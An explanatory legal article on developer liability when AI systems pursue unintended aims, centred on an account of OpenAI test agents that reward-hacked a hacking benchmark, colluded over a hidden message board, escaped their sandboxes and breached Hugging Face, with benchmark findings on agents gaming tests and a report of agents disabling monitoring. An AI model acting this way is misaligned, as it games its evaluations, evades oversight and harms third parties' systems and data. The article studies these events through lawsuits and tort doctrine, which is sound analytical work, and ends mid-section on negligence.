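# Developer liability when AI systems act against their intended goals

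## What the law asks when an AI system does what nobody wanted

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of a company that trains an AI model, or builds a system around one, for the harm that the system causes. Responsibility is fairly easy to place when somebody wanted the harm or a program broke, but harder when a system worked capably toward an aim that neither its developer nor its user had chosen. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's computers while looking for answers to their test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI, and in the United States little regulation applies before a model is released. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, for now, the field is largely left to tort law, the old and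 mostly judge-made law about who must pay for injuries.

### Unintended aims, misuse and mistakes

Suppose a developer tells an AI system to pass a programming test, and instead of solving the problems, the system finds the file that holds the answers and copies them. It earns the same marks, but the developer wanted working programs. An unintended aim is a goal, or a way of reaching a goal, that a system pursues although its developer did not want it. AI researchers call the general condition misalignment. Reward hacking is the specific case in which a system earns the score without doing the task.

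AI agents, meaning software that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction, often take invalid shortcuts when they get the chance. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to the validity of the result lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents frequently submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure measures how often agents take a shortcut when one is available, not how often they cheat in daily work.

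*SpecBench* (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary programming. It gave agents a written specification and visible tests, then checked their code with hidden tests that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the shortfall on the hidden ones grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. One supposed compiler, a program that should translate any code into machine instructions, consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs.

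Other harms can look much the same to the person who suffers them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts harms by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do damage against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, the system has no information that its action will do damage. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "misalignment" for harm that the system causes "knowingly" and against the developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, although the system has the information that they are wrong.

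Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" far more loosely than a lawyer would, and include a bias that training has left in the model as a kind of instinct. In law, proof that a human defendant meant to do harm can turn an accident into an intentional wrong and raise the damages. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington research institute, draws the line differently from Shah and colleagues and counts any departure from what developers or users intended, even a model advising someone to walk to the car wash. It places hallucinations (accidental false statements) at the mild end of a spectrum, and deception in the service of a goal much further toward the serious end.

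Some incidents belong under more than one heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page carries them out. To the user, the agent's aim seems to come from nowhere, but the attacker wanted it to act this way.

The classification affects who pays. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how English law treats harm from AI. According to *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the panel thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer (whoever puts the system to work in a product, service or business) would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.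 For misuse by a bad actor, the panel expects liability only where the system was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. A developer may therefore be more exposed when nobody wanted the harm, because no other wrongdoer stands between the developer and the victim.

### How a system comes by such an aim

Developers shape a modern model's behaviour with examples and rewards rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts the model until it earns more reward. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describing such systems as "grown more than they are built". Unintended aims can enter at several points.

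The objective a developer sets may leave out part of what the developer wants, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. For example, a developer who wants correct answers cannot check them all, and so rewards answers that human evaluators approve instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which this kind of feedback made systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being correct.

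A system may also earn its reward in a way its developer overlooked. A program trained to win a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly for points, and never finished the race. Training can then reinforce such behavior. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack, and found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent and that the training had reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to try similar things later.

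In other cases, the objective is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from its training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nothing in the training had distinguished getting the coin from going to that place, and the agent had learned to do the second.

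A claimant who must point to somebody's mistake will find that easier with some of these causes than with others. If the objective had a gap, a court can examine the developer's choice of that objective. If training rewarded cheating, the training records may contain evidence of it. A case like the coin experiment is harder, because the claimant would have to argue that a careful developer would have moved the coin during training or tested what happened when it moved.

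### Fault, strict liability and liability for others

A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. The patient can bring a civil lawsuit for money. Tort law is meant to compensate victims, deter dangerous conduct and sometimes punish it. In the United States, it is mostly state law.

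In tort, a company's basic duty is to take reasonable care toward everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. This duty doesn't depend on any agreement, so it covers even people who have never heard of the company. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies it to an imagined case in which a user tells a general-purpose model to make money and the model does so by breaking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. According to the paper, the developer is plausibly liable under existing law if it failed to take reasonable precautions against this kind of malfunction.

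That condition makes it a claim in negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The account holder has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A developer that did everything a careful developer would have done owes nothing, however large the loss.

Under strict liability, a developer can be liable for harm even if it was careful. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add more. They also apply it to sellers of defective products, although van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American product liability is strict in some respects and close to negligence in others. One argument for strict liability is that a business can often bear or insure against a loss more easily than the person harmed.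 One reason to prefer negligence for general-purpose models, given by Ramakrishnan, is that it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit may build or release less than would be best for everyone.

Liability also depends on whose conduct the claimant complains about. Direct liability is for one's own wrong, while vicarious liability is for somebody else's. The usual example of vicarious liability is an employee who causes a collision while driving a company car on company business. The employer must pay even if it chose and supervised the driver impeccably, though it ordinarily does not pay for what employees do outside the scope of their employment. The employer may also be directly liable for the same collision if its own carelessness contributed. Gabison and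 Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list negligent hiring and negligent supervision among the grounds for direct liability.

A direct liability claim against an AI developer concerns how its staff trained, tested and released the system. A vicarious liability claim would concern what the system did, as if it were the developer's employee.

### Two meanings of "agent"

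The law has long dealt with people who act through others. In agency law, a legal agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The third party is an outsider whom the legal agent deals with or injures.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts an incident from the *New York Times* that shows how tempting it is to treat software as a legal agent, standing between a principal and a third party. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If a human assistant had made the agreement, Heyneman would be the principal and the organisers the third party, and a court would ask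 whether the assistant had authority to commit him to that sum.

The software fits the role of legal agent less neatly, because an agency relationship requires both sides to agree and, as Gabison and Xian note, current language models cannot. The word "agent" obscures this problem because it has other meanings in computing. It generally means a program that plans and acts. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, it means anything that takes actions and receives rewards, including the boat in the racing game. Neither meaning implies a principal, so a company that sells a customer an "agent" has not necessarily provided a legal one.

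Economists use a related term, the principal-agent problem, for the difficulty of getting someone to act for you as you wish when they know more than you and may want something else. This problem does arise with AI systems, because people who delegate to them often cannot see what they are doing. The usual remedies, monitoring and incentives, work only if the people delegating understand what drives the system's behavior.

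### From the developer to the stranger

Several parties usually stand between the people who trained a model and the person it harms. A developer trains the model or builds the system, a deployer puts it into a product or service, and a user gives it a task. The person harmed may be someone else, such as a stranger whose bank account has been emptied. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* sets out the UK taskforce's finer division of this chain into data providers, developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build), application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the taskforce's work.

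Businesses along the chain can settle most of their disputes by contract and limit what they owe one another. Tort matters so much here because an injured stranger has no contract with them. It is debatable who in the chain should pay. Gabison and Xian observe that users may be unable to spot a defect in an AI agent or repair one they find, which supports holding liable whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, often the provider. Providers reply that they cannot anticipate everything customers will do with their systems. Yao describes the resulting gap, in which a system may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. On the taskforce's reading, English law partly supports the providers. The maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is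 mostly safe from claims over uses it could not foresee.

The chain can also be a single company. When a company tests its own model, it is the developer, deployer and user, so it has no customer to blame for the outcome.

### An actor that the law does not recognise

The AI system itself is not on this list of possible defendants because the law in most jurisdictions has never recognised AI systems as legal persons. Only a legal person can owe a duty, be a party to a lawsuit or pay damages, and an AI system has no money of its own. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that companies are legal persons as well as human beings, so a legal person does not need a body or a mind. Researchers at LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, add that because an AI system is not a legal person, courts generally cannot call its actions legal or illegal.

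This is a particular problem for vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable only if someone else has committed a wrong. The UK taskforce concludes, in Whittaker's summary, that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts. An employer can be liable when an employee uses AI wrongfully, because the wrong is then the employee's.

Scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that existing law can cope, because courts have always inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes and can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals without treating the system as a person. LawAI proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further, because they expect AI systems to pursue their own goals in many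 places where their owners cannot fully control them. They propose a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and run by AI systems, that would hold property and lose it if it had to pay damages. Courts could start attributing AI systems' conduct to humans immediately, but they would still have to decide which human to hold responsible and on what ground.

California's AB 316, which Yao discusses, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system's autonomy is a sufficient defence on its own. The claimant must still identify a wrong for which a legal person is responsible, even when nobody intended the system's aim. That wrong might be a careless decision in training or testing, or a defect in something the developer sold. It might also be the software's own conduct, if a court were willing to treat the software like an employee. If the claimant can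 establish none of these, the claimant bears the loss.

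## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models when they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the models' developer, deployer and user. A nonprofit and California's Attorney General have each sued OpenAI over the attack. Both plaintiffs must connect OpenAI to an intrusion that, by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company intended.

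### What the agents did

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular weakness. The agent must exploit that weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

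OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another through a shared internal service for software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

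Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But the agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer operated. According to Hugging Face's own forensic analysis, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes it, their goal was to steal test solutions. On either account, the agents sought a passing score by means OpenAI did not want, which makes this a case of reward hacking.

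The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online and weaknesses in the platform. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and took private data, including a file from a user's account. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. As staging posts, they used an account at a company OpenAI does not name and a customer's application hosted by the cloud provider Modal.

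### What OpenAI's staff knew

The weeks before the attack matter at least as much to the lawsuits as the attack itself. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report mixes events that staff noticed at the time with events that investigators reconstructed afterwards. The table separates the two.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed at the time, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get past the internet block during training, began leaving notes for one another, and used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file | Nothing reported |
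| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this date an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security alert led responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |
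| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet by another route and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on 19 July; evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

In early July, OpenAI removed the login credential that the agents had been sharing, blocked the weak points it had found and told the maker of the package service about the flaw. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

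The independent investigation provides good evidence about the agents but very little about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand unredacted transcripts but only six days on the premises, and their remit excluded both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. Much of the public record on what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself.

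Accounts differ on when and how OpenAI discovered the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies then matched their evidence. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

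### Other incidents

The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other targets named in the complaint: RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language; DseWiki, a German website; the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; and Australian government websites, from which agents took data. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says that in some cases the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

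Other developers face similar allegations. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups allege that several of these companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. They attribute two incidents to Anthropic's models: a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to the state of Georgia's paywalled vote-count data. These allegations support OpenAI's argument that the whole industry has the problem, but they also make it harder for any developer to claim that such behaviour came as a surprise.

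### The nonprofit's case

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI on 29 September. CNBC reported that this appears to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The claim relies on two California statutes. One is Section 502 of the Penal Code, the state's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for hostile code.

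Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data concerned can bring a civil lawsuit under section 502. LASST owns none of the computers or data involved, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claimant under that law can treat the breach of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice, and so can rely on section 502 without owning or leasing the computers or data.

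LASST also makes a claim that does not depend on section 502. It argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving outsiders to bear the costs of its unsafe decisions, as reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). California's courts have not settled on one test for unfairness toward the public. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has already set. OpenAI has a reasonable defense under the first test because it runs these evaluations to find out what its models can do before it releases them. LASST can reply that a test can be useful without being run on a system that agents had broken out of a few days earlier.

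Before a court considers any of this, LASST has to show standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004 a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. LASST argues that it lost staff time because of the attack. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims in its complaint that employees spent dozens of working hours away from other projects to explain the attack to officials, other organisations and the public. LASST had held three briefings by the time it sued.

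The state's Supreme Court supported this theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), accepting that an organisation loses something of value when its staff spend time countering a practice that threatens its mission. The association had diverted 200 to 250 hours to help doctors deal with an insurer's policy. LASST's hours are fewer, and time spent preparing a lawsuit does not count. OpenAI can also argue that briefing people about an AI incident is ordinary work for an AI safety group. Still, LASST seems to have a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement, and probably a better chance than it would have in federal court.

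A case in Hawaii illustrates that risk. An AI safety advocate asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures. The claims included public nuisance and negligent design. According to the summary in Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the court found that the plaintiff lacked standing, since general alarm about AI was not enough, but gave leave to amend most of the claims.

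LASST seeks no damages, largely because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't allow private claimants to recover them. They can obtain only an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and the return of money that the defendant took from them. LASST never paid OpenAI anything that a court could order returned. LASST says it wants an injunction, and its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that an order might push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

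However, the requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through AI agents. That wording would not have covered the July attack if OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, but this gives engineers little idea of what to change.

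OpenAI calls the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

Most elements of section 502 look easy to satisfy. The agents accessed Hugging Face's systems without its permission, and data left those systems. The requirement that the defendant act "knowingly" is much harder to satisfy. Under the Penal Code's general definition, a person acts knowingly if they know the facts that bring their conduct within the statute, even if they don't know that the conduct is illegal. For OpenAI to have acted knowingly, it seems that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's must have known that its agents were getting into computers that belonged to others.

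LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The public chronology contains little evidence of actual knowledge of the attack on Hugging Face. No alert before 19 July is reported to have concerned Hugging Face, and the first known link came a week after the intrusion had ended. LASST has a stronger argument if it can define more broadly what the employees or officers had to know. By late May an internal team had seen agents on the internet without permission, and by 5 July responders had found that agents could seize control of a service meant to confine them. LASST can argue that a company that restarts the same tests two days later knows that its agents enter systems they have no right to enter, even if it cannot predict which system they will enter next.

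One difficulty is that the knowledge was scattered. One team had seen the message board in May, responders investigated it in June, and the leaders did not grasp its importance in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court in Boston held that a jury could add together what different employees of a bank knew. Other courts have been wary of attributing a guilty state of mind to a company when no single person in it had one.

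Wilful blindness, as the US Supreme Court defined it in a 2011 patent case, requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's conduct does not fit this definition well. Its responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and shut the service down after the second. They may have drawn the wrong conclusion on 27 June, and OpenAI may have restarted the service too soon, but a poor investigation is ordinarily evidence of carelessness. To prove wilful blindness, LASST would need internal documents showing that somebody expected another escape and chose not to look.

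OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, with reduced safeguards and a recent history of escapes. Even if no particular agent was likely to attack anyone, it may have been close to certain that some agent would. Tort law treats a result as intended when the actor knows it is substantially certain to follow, but courts are reluctant to extend that rule to statistical knowledge. For example, a builder who puts up enough towers can be nearly sure that some worker will get hurt, but courts do not treat the injury as intended for that reason.

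LASST could argue that the agents themselves had the required knowledge. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". LASST cites this finding and alleges that the agents accessed Hugging Face "knowingly". The law ordinarily attributes employees' knowledge to their company when they are acting within their jobs. But that rule applies to people, and a court would first have to accept that text generated by a model can be evidence of a legally relevant mental state. Gervais and Nay's view that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it would favour LASST. The UK taskforce's view of vicarious liability would weigh against LASST, though it concerns English law. No California court appears to have decided the question.

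### The Morris worm

American courts have dealt before with programs that spread to other people's computers without further direction from the people who wrote them. An early case began in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a "worm", a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on the internet. He wanted to show how poor network security was and designed the worm to spread without attracting attention. It copied itself much faster than he expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding.

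A jury convicted Morris under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which then punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused damage. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had meant his program to get into computers where he had no account.

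Morris did not choose the individual machines his worm entered, and he had lost control of it by the time it caused damage, but the court still treated the access as his. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that nobody was directing the agents when they reached Hugging Face.

The comparison favours OpenAI on intent. Morris intended the entry but not the damage, while OpenAI, on the evidence so far, intended neither. It told its agents to break into targets it had set up for the purpose, which is lawful. LASST might answer that OpenAI intended hacking and the agents only hit the wrong target, much as a person who throws a punch at one man and hits another is still liable for battery. But throwing the punch was wrongful whichever man it hit. OpenAI had every right to attack its own test programs, so it had no unlawful intention that could transfer to Hugging Face.

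Congress has amended the federal Act since Morris's conviction, but its provisions on unauthorised access and damage still require intentional access or intentional damage. A person who gains access intentionally can be liable for damage they caused recklessly, or even without fault, but recklessness about the access itself is not enough. The Act also allows victims to sue for their losses, but expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Neither the federal Act nor California's statute was written for cases in which the defendant's software planned the attack, but California's "knowingly" is somewhat easier to prove than the federal "intentionally", which may be one reason LASST relied on state law.

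### The bar on blaming the AI

LASST answers much of this with section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which AB 316 created and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The section bars OpenAI from pleading that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents' independent decisions broke the connection between its conduct and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument when a second person intervenes. For example, if a driver leaves a car unlocked and a thief runs somebody over in it, the driver may escape liability because the thief chose to steal and drive the car.

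The section only removes a defence. It creates no right to sue and doesn't attribute the AI's state of mind to the company. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. LASST must still prove that OpenAI caused the access, that Hugging Face had not permitted it, that OpenAI acted knowingly, and that LASST itself lost money or property as a result. LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer" of the AI "and it is thus responsible", but the statute doesn't make a company responsible merely because it developed and deployed the AI.

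The parties will probably dispute the boundary, because "we did not know" can sound much like "the AI did it by itself". Suppose OpenAI's witnesses testify that no employee was aware of the attack until 20 July. LASST can object that this is the forbidden defence in different words. OpenAI can answer that it is denying something the claimant has to prove, not raising a defence. OpenAI's reading seems better. If the section stopped defendants from denying knowledge, every law that depends on what a person knew would impose strict liability whenever AI was involved, and one would expect a legislature that wanted so large a change to say so.

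The section's wording is a smaller problem for LASST, because it refers to AI that has caused "a harm to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST lost some working hours because it decided to respond. A court that reads "harm" narrowly could hold that the section does not apply to LASST's case.

### The Attorney General's case

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November on behalf of the people of the state, after an investigation that began in September. Public officers may enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, so the dispute about diverted staff hours does not affect his case. He also chose claims that largely avoid the question of whether OpenAI knew about the access. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use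 a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

The first claim is public nuisance. Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that is harmful to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. Traditional examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads, and the traditional remedy is abatement, an order to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

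States have tried to extend public nuisance law to products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former manufacturers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to let the state use public nuisance against an opioid manufacturer. California is therefore a comparatively good place to bring such a claim. Liability in *ConAgra* depended on knowledge of the hazard, so the state would have to show that OpenAI knew its testing endangered outsiders. The May, June and July warnings are much better evidence of that than of knowledge of the attack on Hugging Face.

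The Attorney General's case is weakest on whether the harm was public. The attack hit one company directly and lasted two and a half days. To show public harm, the Attorney General treats OpenAI's testing as a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet, and relies on the incidents at other organisations. It is uncertain whether a risk to everyone counts as a present interference with the rights of the public. OpenAI can also argue that there is little left to abate. It says that it has disabled ExploitGym, stopped all training and use of the research model and restricted its agents' access to the internet. The Attorney General answers that the trouble has continued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to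 suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes under robust monitoring, while it was breaking its own internal policies. A statement can violate this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the speaker did not mean to deceive. The deception claim therefore depends less than any other claim on what the agents did or what OpenAI knew about Hugging Face. It would be almost as strong if the agents had escaped and done no damage. OpenAI will presumably argue that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that they described its aims accurately.

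The state wants an injunction, abatement, the surrender of profits from the practices it complains of, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of the money would compensate Hugging Face. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. It would be $1.75 million if each of the 700 agents were a violation, and $44 million if each of the 17,600 actions were one. Misleading statements can lead to much larger penalties, because a court may count every time the company communicated them. A California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million on that basis in 2022, against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

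OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted documents. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can demand internal messages through the court and question employees under oath. That evidence could also matter to LASST, because its case depends heavily on what particular people knew.

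### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face is not a party to either case. Whitmer called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting. Whitmer attributed this inaction to "structural reasons", which Bot Mutiny's account does not explain. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face before the attack and has worked with it on the investigation, so suing could hurt Hugging Face's business. That may be why it has not sued, but this is only a guess. Hugging Face did contact the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

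Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer to the Attorney General was not yet due. In LASST's case, the early disputes will likely be over whether LASST has standing and whether the alleged facts, if true, amount to knowledge.

Hugging Face still has time to bring its own claim. Under section 502, the owner of a computer has three years to sue and can recover compensation, which LASST cannot. Hugging Face would have no trouble establishing standing, since the agents entered its own servers, but it would face the same difficulty proving knowledge. It could avoid that difficulty by suing in negligence, which requires proof of carelessness rather than knowledge.

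## Whether OpenAI took reasonable care: negligence applied to the same attack

Neither lawsuit over the July attack includes a negligence claim, though parts of LASST's suit come close to one. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST faults OpenAI for failing to restrain hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control. If Hugging Face brought a negligence claim in a California court, it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, but not that OpenAI knew of the attack. To prove causation, it would have to show that the loss would not have happened without the breach (factual cause) and that the two are connected closely enough for a court to make OpenAI pay (legal cause).

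### Duty

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that a worker could foreseeably carry COVID-19 home from work. It still held that employers owed no duty to their workers' families, largely because the lawsuits could have overwhelmed businesses and courts. OpenAI could ask for a similar exception. It was testing what its models could do before releasing them, and a developer that fears lawsuits from strangers may test less. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts should sometimes rule out a duty in order to protect activities that benefit outsiders.

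Hugging Face has the better argument here. OpenAI created this danger itself by running a hacking test on agents trained to be persistent, with their safety filters off, whereas employers did not start the pandemic. The rule that companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from other people's wrongdoing does not apply, because there was no other wrongdoer. A court also has no need to exempt testing altogether, because it can consider the value of testing when it decides how much care OpenAI owed.

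### Breach and the Hand formula

OpenAI breached its duty if it took less care than a reasonably careful company would have taken in its position. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. A defendant owes a precaution when the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L):

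B < P × L

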